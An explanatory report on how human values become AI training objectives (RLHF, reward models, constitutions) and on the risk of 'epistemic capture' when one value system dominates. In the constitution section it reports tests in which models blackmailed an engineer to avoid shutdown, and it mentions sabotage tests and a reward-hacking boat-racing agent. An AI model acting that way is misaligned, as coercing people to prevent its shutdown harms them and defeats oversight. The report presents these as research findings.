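# Epistemic capture and the risk of aligning AI to a single set of values

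## How human values become a training objective

AI alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions or values. Most of the discussion today concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers first train such a model on a large amount of text, much of it from the web. The model can then continue a document but is not much use for answering questions, so developers train it further to do well on some measure of what people want from it. Some critics worry that this measure may reflect one set of values among many, and that if a large part of a society turns to the model for facts and advice, people may begin to think by the standards built into it and find them hard to question.

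The philosopher Iason Gabriel splits alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that the two can be fully separated, because the choice of training method may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a central method in the field, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This suits moral theories based on maximising some good, such as utilitarianism. It suits theories of rights less well, since a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do.

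### Values, choices and data

A woman may want to sleep more but still read the news on her phone until one in the morning. A system that learns from her phone has only a record of her taps, which doesn't show that she values rest.

Gabriel lists six things an AI could follow: a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, the person's objective interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. Following literal instructions fails in familiar ways. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Revealed preferences can be observed, but people choose things that harm them, have preferences about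 how others should live, and often learn to want less when they have been deprived. Many different sets of goals would also explain the same behaviour equally well. Aiming at values avoids some of these problems, but Gabriel points out that in practice a developer can only align a system with somebody's *beliefs* about value, and so has to choose whose beliefs to use.

Technical researchers have mostly worked with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent did not say whose values they meant. The 82 per cent figure partly reflects the sampling, since they started from four well-known papers on learning from human feedback and gathered work that cites them. Sampling less easily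 explains the missing definitions, because McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, studied a different sample of 172 articles, found mostly through a database search, and also reported that any definitions given were "diverse and often shallow".

The data used to train a language model reflect values even less directly than the woman's taps do. They typically record which of two texts a paid stranger liked better.

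### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses OpenAI's 2022 training recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as its model example.

The process begins with roughly ten thousand examples of questions and good answers, which teach the model to follow a question with an answer. Without them, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

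Next, a labeler reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use comparisons because most people can say which of two poems about a goldfish they prefer, but nobody can write a formula for a good one (Lambert's example). The labeler only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other, so it may still be incorrect. Some interfaces collect more than a choice between the two. In one early project at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it.

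From these wins and losses the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives each answer one number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that puts out a score where the original would put out the next word. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

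Here P is the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula follows from assuming that each answer has a hidden strength, and that A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the answer's score and dividing through gives the formula.

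When the scores are equal, A's chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

The reward model's scores start out arbitrary, and training corrects them. For each recorded comparison, a program calculates the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. When the model gives answer A a 95 per cent chance, the error is about 0.05 if the labeler picked A and about 3 if the labeler picked B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average error. InstructGPT's developers did this with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model is useful because, after training, it can score answers that no labeler has seen.

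### Raising the score

In the last step the language model writes answers to a further batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score has now become the heart of the objective, the measure that training pushes a system to do well on. It is only a stand-in for what labelers like, however, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

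objective = average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage. The developer sets β. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further away to raise its score. β also determines how far the labelers' preferences override the model's earlier habits, so choosing it is not a purely technical decision.

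RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes recipes from 2025 and 2026 in which developers put much of their effort into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on correctness rather than human preference. Another common method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it solves the same mathematical problem as RLHF and learns from the same kind of data. For prompts without checkable answers, some developers have one model write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt, and another model grade answers against it. Questions about how to live or what is fair also lack checkable answers, so training on them relies on preference data, rubrics, or a written statement of values.

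### Training from a written constitution

Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a language model's judgment at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, human judgments are noisy but not heavily biased overall, while a model's judgments are consistent but repeat the same bias. The best mixture of the two is still an open question.

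A model that judges answers needs criteria, which can come from a constitution, a developer's written statement of the values and conduct its model should follow. Anthropic introduced training from such a text in 2022 as Constitutional AI, which has two steps. First, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle from the constitution, and revises it. The model repeats the critique and revision several times with different principles, and the developer then trains it on the final versions. Second, a model receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. These picks replace the labelers' choices, and the rest of the pipeline, including the reward model, stays the same.

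In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the text the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction should agree with it. Claude also uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI first published its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior", and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it.

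*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's own methods, shows most clearly how a document changes a model's behaviour. The team trains a model on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that live up to it, then on example conversations, and finally by reinforcement learning in varied settings. In a fictional test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, training on the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. For some of the example conversations, Claude rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1 per cent of similar tests, compared with 19 per cent without the rewriting.

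So a text can alter behaviour in situations it never mentions. But the tests concern blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, where hardly anyone disputes the right answer, so they give little idea of how firmly a constitution steers a model on divisive matters. Researchers also disagree about how long the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that it survived later reinforcement learning, while *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence on this kind of training as mixed. Kutasov's team also lists ensuring that training rewards agree with the constitution as an unsolved problem, so the two may push a model towards different behaviour.

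### Pluralism, monism and relativism

A value system is a connected set of views about what matters and how to settle conflicts between goods. Philosophers disagree about what such a system should look like, and three of their positions are easy to confuse.

Suppose a family learns that their grandmother has a few months to live and must decide whether to tell her. A value monist holds that a single basic value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else. If that value is happiness, the monist asks which choice will leave the people concerned happier, and honesty matters only as a means to that end. A value pluralist holds that honesty and kindness each matter in their own right, and that neither reduces to the other or to some third value. On this view, the family can still decide well or badly, but either choice may sacrifice something valuable. A relativist thinks the question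 has an answer only by the standards of some culture or group. Silence is right by the standards of a culture that shields the dying from bad news and wrong by those of another culture, and no higher standard ranks the two.

Pluralism is a claim about how many basic values there are, and a pluralist may well believe that honesty and kindness apply to everyone. Writers on AI often confuse it with relativism. Smart and colleagues, for example, write that pluralism recognises values as "culturally relative".

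A single value system need not be monist. Anthropic's constitution describes balancing honesty with compassion, which sounds pluralist, but it is still one system, and it ranks its main priorities for cases of conflict. Similarly, a developer who trains on a single score need not believe in a single basic value, since the score might record an overall judgment based on several. It is hard to infer a developer's philosophy from a training method. When Smart's team tried to classify papers as monist or pluralist, its annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time.

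### Where many views become one number or one text

The decisive step in the standard pipeline is fitting the reward model, whose score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on who is judging. Suppose a hundred labelers compare two answers to a question about assisted dying, and seventy prefer A. The gap in scores that best fits this result is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all hundred were nearly indifferent and each had a 70 per cent chance of picking A. The Bradley-Terry model treats the thirty dissenting choices as random variation in a single shared preference, so the scores alone can't show that the labelers were split into two camps. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best compresses "a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". Some of this compression happens earlier, when the developer chooses the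 labelers, writes their instructions and reduces their graded judgments to wins and losses. Reinforcement learning then uses the single score to train a model that serves everyone.

With a constitution, the narrowing happens largely before training starts, while the developer drafts the text. Unlike a single number, a constitution can name several goods, give reasons, and instruct the model to present more than one side of a dispute. But it still contains one account of how to weigh those goods, and a model usually applies that account to individual cases. On the assisted-dying question, a hundred labelers split seventy to thirty. A single feedback model that compares the same two answers a hundred times under the same principle may well choose the same answer every time, in which case the training data would not reflect the thirty minority votes.

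## What epistemic capture means

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and how people decide what to believe. Writers on AI use "epistemic capture" without an agreed definition. An early use is in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024), a paper about what happens to public knowledge once people get most of it through chatbots and similar systems.

Alignment assumes that people have values of their own, which the developer tries to match. Suppose a developer asks users to rate a chatbot's answers about eating meat. If those users have been asking the same chatbot about meat for five years, their ratings partly reflect its earlier answers, so high ratings are weak evidence that its answers match values they formed independently. Wihbey describes this as "AI aligning with itself" and calls the result "corrupted or pseudo alignment". Wihbey calls the underlying risk "epistemic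 capture or lock-in", apparently treating the two terms as near synonyms.

An anonymous online entry, Orange Pill Wiki's *Epistemic Capture*, uses the phrase differently, to mean that powerful interests shape the categories and measures officials use to think about a field of policy. Somebody profits from capture in this sense, which Wihbey's sense doesn't require.

Based on what the two have in common, this report uses "epistemic capture" to mean that one value system has come to set the categories, questions and standards by which a population forms and checks its beliefs, so that system's influence is hard to notice or contest. Other writers could reasonably define the term differently.

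Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his mother into a care home. The answer divides the question into her safety, his stress and the cost. It mentions duty to a parent, which many families would put first, only as a feeling of guilt that he may need help with. It assumes that the task is to find the best balance, and it treats surveys of residents' well-being as evidence and his priest's advice as opinion. Everything in the answer may be true. One such answer does little harm, because his aunt will soon tell him what it left out. He would be living under epistemic capture if his aunt and his priest had learned to think about such things from the same chatbot, and none of them saw what he owes his mother as a separate question anymore.

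A value system can affect beliefs about facts because somebody has to decide which outcomes to measure, whose word to trust and how much evidence is enough. Several recent papers describe parts of how capture could work, but none of them establishes that it has happened. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), when a model settles on one reading of a disputed concept, the user loses sight of the other reasonable readings and of cases that fit no category. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) points out that influence over knowledge can include changing the norms for weighing evidence. *Technohybridism* (2026) locates the influence in "the repertoire in which beliefs are formulated", so people could disagree with many of a machine's conclusions and still borrow its terms.

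### Captured regulators

The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The obvious ways to capture a regulator are money and jobs, but later writers noticed that industry also changes regulators' minds. *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture* (Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues, 2021) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's remark that regulators may come to see the world as firms do "because they have been convinced".

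The usual name for this is cultural capture. The legal scholar James Kwak, whose work Broulik summarises in an article for ProMarket, warned that it may occur without officials, or even the industry, being aware of it. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven different descriptions of it, so the term is not much more settled than "epistemic capture". They propose a single definition: social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs and behaviour into line with those of the firms they regulate, and push other viewpoints to the margins. *Regulatory Capture's Third Face of Power* (2023), a study of the rules on digital trade in international agreements, describes a case that looked like consensus from outside. Lobbyists extended ideas that officials already held to new issues, and the officials then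 wrote the results into law.

Saltelli and colleagues describe lobbyists as climbing an "epistemic ladder". On the lowest rung, lobbyists dispute the evidence or influence the methods that produce it. Their example is the testing of neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides suspected of harming bees. Bees forage up to nine kilometres from the hive and the poison builds up in them over time, but the tests that regulators accepted did not detect this kind of harm. Researchers who used more realistic exposures did find it, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of test.

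At a higher level, lobbyists join the institutions that judge evidence. The European Commission's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, reports that the group's list of "red lines" for AI disappeared from the final text. At the highest level, lobbyists change the worldview that determines why evidence matters. A lobby group for fossil fuel, chemical, tobacco and other companies devised an "innovation principle", which requires officials to assess how any planned rule would affect innovation. EU governments endorsed it in 2016. Through this principle, lobbyists chose a question that officials must ask about every planned rule, without disputing any finding about a chemical.

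Two of the paper's five authors work for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The five cases illustrate the ladder but don't show how often anyone moves up it. Still, the ladder distinguishes winning an argument from setting the terms on which people argue, and epistemic capture concerns the latter.

Epistemic capture differs from regulatory capture in two ways. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in New Rambler Review, gives Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, which requires that an industry bend regulation away from the public interest by its own "intent and action". Epistemic capture requires no intent. Carpenter and Moss also insist that nobody can show capture without first saying what the public interest is. For a whole society, that would mean first saying which values are right, which is the question in dispute. The working definition therefore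 uses a different benchmark, which is whether people can still question and revise the standards they use. By that benchmark, even a good value system could capture a population.

### Captured values

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar process in people's private lives. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear count of their steps and no similar measure for art or friendship.

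Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or half-formed values is in a setting that offers an explicit, usually simplified version of them, and lets that version dominate their reasoning unmodified. Using a measure as a rough guide doesn't count, provided the person sometimes steps back to ask whether it still serves the larger aim. Value capture can be voluntary, as when people buy a Fitbit hoping it will capture their values a little, which many do.

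Nguyen gives several reasons why the simplified version tends to prevail, none of which depends on bad intentions. People take ease of understanding as a sign of truth, and numbers are easy to understand. Numbers can also be understood without local knowledge. The historian Theodore Porter contrasts the acre with the hide, an old English unit defined as enough land to support a family. The hide better reflected what land was worth to people, but only locals could say how big one was, so distant administrators preferred acres. Simple values are also a pleasure to hold, as in a game where everyone knows the score, and they are easy to defend to others. A student can justify choosing the highest-ranked law school more easily than one that felt right.

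One variant, application capture, would be particularly hard to detect in a society that relied on AI. An academic may sincerely claim to love truth and yet judge each paper by its citations. Similarly, people might still say they value faith, fairness and family while a chatbot supplied their criteria for applying those words, so a survey of their stated values would show no change.

However, Nguyen's account fits developers better than users. A developer who forgets that a reward model's score only stands in for what people want makes the same mistake as John and Shelley. Someone who uses the finished model never sees the score, only prose that they can ask the model to adjust. The man with the ailing mother can tell the chatbot that duty comes first in his family. Fitbit users can't ask the device to count something else, and this rigidity is Nguyen's main complaint about institutional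 measures. Chatbots do offer the same ease and ready-made justifications as those measures, but they are rigid only for users who don't know there is anything to adjust.

Helping to set the standard doesn't solve the problem either. Nguyen once joined a campaign to defend the humanities at a university. The members cared about creative work, but they needed targets that others could track for years, so they settled on numbers of posts and a measure of diversity. Nguyen calls this value swamping. The resulting standard reflects the group's own values, but only those that people can agree on at a large scale.

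### Captured cultures

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses concepts from anthropology to make a similar case about whole cultures. The paper identifies three assumptions in work on alignment: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a value, once precise enough, is suitable to optimise. It calls the result "thin" alignment. The term goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's remark that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and that only someone who knows the people and the setting can tell which they have seen. On this view, a record of clicks or preferences shows what people did but not what they meant by it. The first assumption describes learning from comparisons much better than training from a written constitution, which states its values outright. The third applies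 to both.

Schmer-Galunder argues that when one set of cultural assumptions becomes dominant, it shuts out others by "making alternatives unthinkable", without anyone having to argue against them. The paper's main analogy is German scientific forestry, which from the eighteenth century replaced mixed woods with evenly spaced timber trees. Yields rose and the method became a world standard, but the soil declined and disease and storms did more damage. These problems became visible only after several generations.

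Unlike trees in a planting scheme, though, people can object to how they are sorted. Schmer-Galunder's own example of hidden categories shows this. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to develop much of modern image recognition, sorted people into 2,833 subcategories, some of them crude insults. People took the labels for a neutral taxonomy until the scholar Kate Crawford examined and exposed them. The categories were hard to notice, but a critic with other standards could still find them and say what was wrong.

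### Neighbouring ideas

Political bias is a slant in a system's answers, and people can measure it if they have something else to compare those answers with. A biased newspaper does not capture its readers in a town with three other newspapers. Capture can also occur without partisan bias. A chatbot might treat every party alike and still teach its users to see each public question as a matter of costs and benefits.

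Epistemic capture could result from honest answers to people who wanted them, whereas manipulation bypasses a person's judgment, usually on purpose. Capture also goes further than ordinary deference. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a doctor who abandons their own reasoning in favour of an AI's diagnosis and ends up depending on it without understanding it. This is a loss for the doctor, but a colleague can still check the diagnosis against a biopsy. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests how deference might go further, with the beliefs a person takes from an AI shaping how they interpret later evidence.

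Value lock-in means that a set of values has become so entrenched that nobody can revise it. This could happen without epistemic capture, for example if a dictator imposed values by force on people who saw what was happening and hated it. Capture might also be temporary, for instance if a new generation finds the old terms stale. Each may still reinforce the other. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a forum post, suggests that people's ways of reasoning change their values more than the reverse, and that locked-in reasoning is therefore the bigger danger.

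Epistemic capture differs from misalignment, in which a system fails to act as people intend, because it could follow from a system that does just what its developer wants. LaCroix (2026) argues for asking whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. Epistemic capture could be one such cost of successful alignment. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists homogenised beliefs and centralised norms among the risks of bringing AI into public life.

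The most closely related concept is epistemic subordination. The law essay *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) uses the term for building a knowledge system in which one way of knowing is the default and every other way is a deviation. It describes three stages. First, models learn from the web, where English-speaking, Western and well-educated people have written far more than their share. Training then turns that text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources, so nobody can remove the slant. Finally, alignment adjusts "what the model says without altering what it knows". The essay's example is Google's Gemini, which was instructed to produce diverse images and drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

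Abiri and Towfigh think epistemic capture bypasses the protections minorities have relied on. A religious school can choose the books in its library, but it cannot build a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If it adopts an AI-assisted curriculum, it also brings in a secular Western framework.

Subordination concerns how a model is built and whom it disadvantages, while capture concerns what happens to the people who use it. If the school's pupils spend their lessons arguing with the model, they are subordinated in Abiri and Towfigh's sense but not captured. The two ideas also place the cause differently. If the slant comes from the web text, even a perfectly fair way of combining labelers' preferences would not remove it. But the essay's distinction between what a model says and what it knows is probably too sharp. Anthropic's constitution training had effects well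 beyond the situations in its documents, which a filter on particular answers could not achieve, though the tests had nothing to do with culture.

### Five test cases

Wide agreement is not enough for epistemic capture. Nearly everyone accepts the germ theory of infectious disease, and people use its categories, such as "sterile" and "contagious", without a thought. But it is mainly a theory about facts, and those who doubt it can grow bacteria in a dish. Most people will never do so and trust those who have. A society can therefore avoid capture even if most people can't contest a belief themselves, so long as some can and others would listen. The authority behind germ theory was earned on epistemic grounds, which *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) distinguishes from authority that rests on advantages such as an institution's market position or its power to shape the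 evidence by which others judge its claims.

Suppose everybody used one encyclopedia. Its editors would have some control over standards, because they would decide which subjects deserve an article and which sources count as reliable. But if it cited its sources, readers could check it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts comparing sources for oneself with receiving a single synthesised answer. It warns that users who receive such an answer keep the feeling of understanding but lose the "ability to audit", because the answer's origins are hidden or missing. On that reasoning, the encyclopedia isn't a case of capture, although it would come closer if the people who write its sources started to rely on it too. Much the same would be true of a chatbot that linked to good sources, provided that people followed the links.

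**A state-mandated chatbot.** Suppose a ministry writes a chatbot's constitution, requires schools, courts and newspapers to use it, and bans its rivals. Some governments and owners do shape their models' values, though seldom so completely. Whether the ministry's plan leads to epistemic capture depends on whether citizens adopt the chatbot's standards as their own. Those who consult it only because they must, and don't believe it, have lost much of their freedom but kept their own standards. Because of the mandate, they also know whose views they are hearing. A service that people chose and trusted might change their standards more than a mandated one would. The ministry would be more likely to shape the standards of children who had never learned from anything else.

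A user who chooses a partisan assistant may end up as thoroughly captured as anyone. The assistant supplies the news, the arguments, and the reasons to dismiss whatever the other side says. Having chosen it doesn't protect the user, as Nguyen's Fitbit buyers show. But other people in the country use a rival assistant and would dispute what this one says. The forum post on epistemic lock-in warns of this kind of future, in which people fall into self-reinforcing cycles overseen by AIs, and its example assumes that humanity has broadly got alignment right. The term "capture" fits the party's followers, but the country as a whole is polarised rather than captured.

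**A popular model with a slight lean and many rivals** is a case of ordinary bias, because people can compare it with the rivals and notice the lean. That changes if the rivals lean the same way, since ten chatbots that share one set of standards offer no more protection than one. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* warns that similar systems, trained on overlapping data for overlapping objectives, could make both people's beliefs and the ways they justify them more alike.

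### Three conditions

The cases suggest that epistemic capture requires three conditions together. Enough of a population must rely on the same standards, whether these come through one product or many. There must be control over those standards, not just over particular answers. And people must have lost the means to contest them, including rival standards still in use, sources they can trace, and critics whom others are willing to hear. Germ theory has enormous reach and considerable influence over standards, but it doesn't qualify because people still have the means to contest it. All three conditions are matters of degree, so a society could be partly captured, or captured on some subjects and free on others.

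The third condition is the hardest to observe. If capture is hard to notice, people who don't object may be either captured or content, and a critic could claim capture whatever the evidence showed. Chesterfield and colleagues faced the same difficulty with regulators and drew up 33 behavioural indicators. For AI, researchers might check whether regular users can still state a view the model leaves out, in words its holders would accept, or whether they can name anything that would count against the model's framing of a question.

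Losses of this kind may deepen. *AI for Epistemics*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that people with poor tools for reasoning are worse at recognising better ones, and so worse at replacing the tools they have. It gives the example of Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. But the essay also acknowledges self-correcting forces, and argues that AI could just as easily make people's reasoning much better.

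### The argument in four steps

The premises below state the worry about aligning AI to a single objective more exactly. Premise 1 is that when seventy labelers outvote thirty, the views of the thirty may leave no trace in the model. Premise 2 adds that these losses follow a pattern. Someone who thought the lost views came evenly from all sides could accept the first premise and reject the second. Premise 3 concerns the model's effect on individual users, and premise 4 its effect on society. Both depend on the AI being widely used.

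The four premises are only assumptions so far, but they don't have to be certain, because the conclusion is about a risk. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. That would be too low to predict the outcome with confidence, but high enough to make it a serious risk.

1. Turning many people's values into one objective discards some of them.
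2. What survives favours one value system.
3. People who rely on the AI come to think by its standards.
4. A population that does so loses the means to correct those standards.

Therefore, even successful alignment to one objective risks epistemic capture.

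## What is lost when many people's values become one score

The first premise, that turning many people's values into one objective discards some of them, could be true for two reasons. Some values may not fit on a numerical scale, even for one person. Or each person's values may fit well enough, but combining many people's scales into one may discard some of them.

### Values without a common measure

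The value pluralist Isaiah Berlin held that basic values often conflict and that some are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates two that matter for a training score. On the weaker idea, a person can rank two things but can't say how much better one is than the other, as may happen when oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal. On the stronger idea, which Joseph Raz defended, the two things can't be ranked at all.

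The weaker kind does no harm as long as a system only has to rank answers. If a person can put ten answers in order, we can number them from one to ten and preserve every comparison. But the standard pipeline also uses the gaps between scores. Reinforcement learning raises an average score, so it may make the answer to one question slightly worse if that makes the answer to another much better. This tradeoff only makes sense if the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

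The stronger kind is harder to fit into a single score, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Suppose a woman is choosing between careers in accounting and skydiving and finds neither better. If she found them equal, an extra hundred pounds a year for the accountant should make her prefer accounting. It probably wouldn't, so she doesn't find them equal, and no pair of numbers describes her view.

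A reward model handles this better than one might expect because it predicts probabilities. If the extra hundred pounds gives accounting a score lead of 0.05, the predicted chance that she picks it rises only to 51 per cent, which is about right as a prediction of what people will pick. But the scores would look the same if she didn't care which career she had, and a system that maximises the score would pick the better-paid accounting job every time.

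People trade very different values off against each other every day, often sensibly, but this doesn't show that they measure them on one scale. A nurse who takes an extra night shift gives up an evening with her children for money, and a common argument is that she must therefore have some rate of exchange between the two. But she might sell a Tuesday evening for £80 and refuse any sum for the evening of her daughter's birthday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher David Wiggins, who suggested calling two values incommensurable when no single rate of exchange between them holds in every situation.

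But a score could record both of the nurse's choices if it depended on the date, and a reward model's score does depend on the whole prompt. Incommensurability is therefore a strong argument against a fixed exchange rate between values, but a weaker one against scoring each case separately. A score may misdescribe some of a reasonably consistent person's values and still reproduce nearly all of that person's choices, so most of the support for the first premise has to come from what happens when people disagree.

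### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, restate it for people who train AI. Suppose that there are at least three possible answers and that every labeler ranks all of them. Arrow looked for a rule that would combine the rankings into one and meet four conditions:

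- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- Its result is a complete and consistent order, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how people rank those two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all four are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

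People sometimes take this to mean that fair aggregation is impossible. Conitzer and colleagues draw a milder lesson, which is that a fair rule has to give up the independence condition. Many rules then become available, and the difficulty is that they disagree. The paper's example has 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
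| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant run-off voting removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the answers head to head. A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, which puts B first. Each of the three answers therefore wins under some reasonable rule, and the voters' rankings don't determine which rule to use.

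Arrow's theorem does not show that any values disappear in training. It concerns rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel. It is also about producing a single ranking, whereas a language model can give different answers on different occasions or describe several views in one answer. Reward models also don't satisfy the theorem's independence condition.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

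*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that influences a labeler's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the labeler is. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that, for comparisons, scores each answer by the average rate at which it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

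If the model's scores imply that an answer wins less often on average than it really does, raising that answer's score will reduce the error. Training therefore stops only when the predicted average win rate of every answer matches the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the final scores rank the answers by their real win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

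Suppose 60 per cent of labelers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

If A and B were the only answers, A would win by 60 to 40. Adding C, which nobody puts first, makes B the winner, because everyone prefers B to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these win rates gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning may then amplify B's small lead until the AI gives B almost every time, an effect called preference collapse.

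*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head, as A does. But B is not obviously the wrong winner, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over intense support, and that its critics think it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The example also shows that the majority does not always prevail, as it did when seventy labelers outvoted thirty, because here most people prefer A to B and B still wins.

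The result also depends heavily on things that have nothing to do with anyone's values, which is harder to defend. If the developer's sample contains four paraphrases of A, and labelers split evenly between any two of them, A's average win rate becomes 0.54 and B's becomes 0.52. A leads again, though nobody has changed their mind. Such near-copies are common because language models readily produce them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but somebody then has to decide which answers count as close.

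Many developers also reduce each set of labels to the majority's choice before they train the reward model. A wins both of its contests by majority, so this step would make A the winner again. The labelers could also change the result by lying. If the 60 per cent claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

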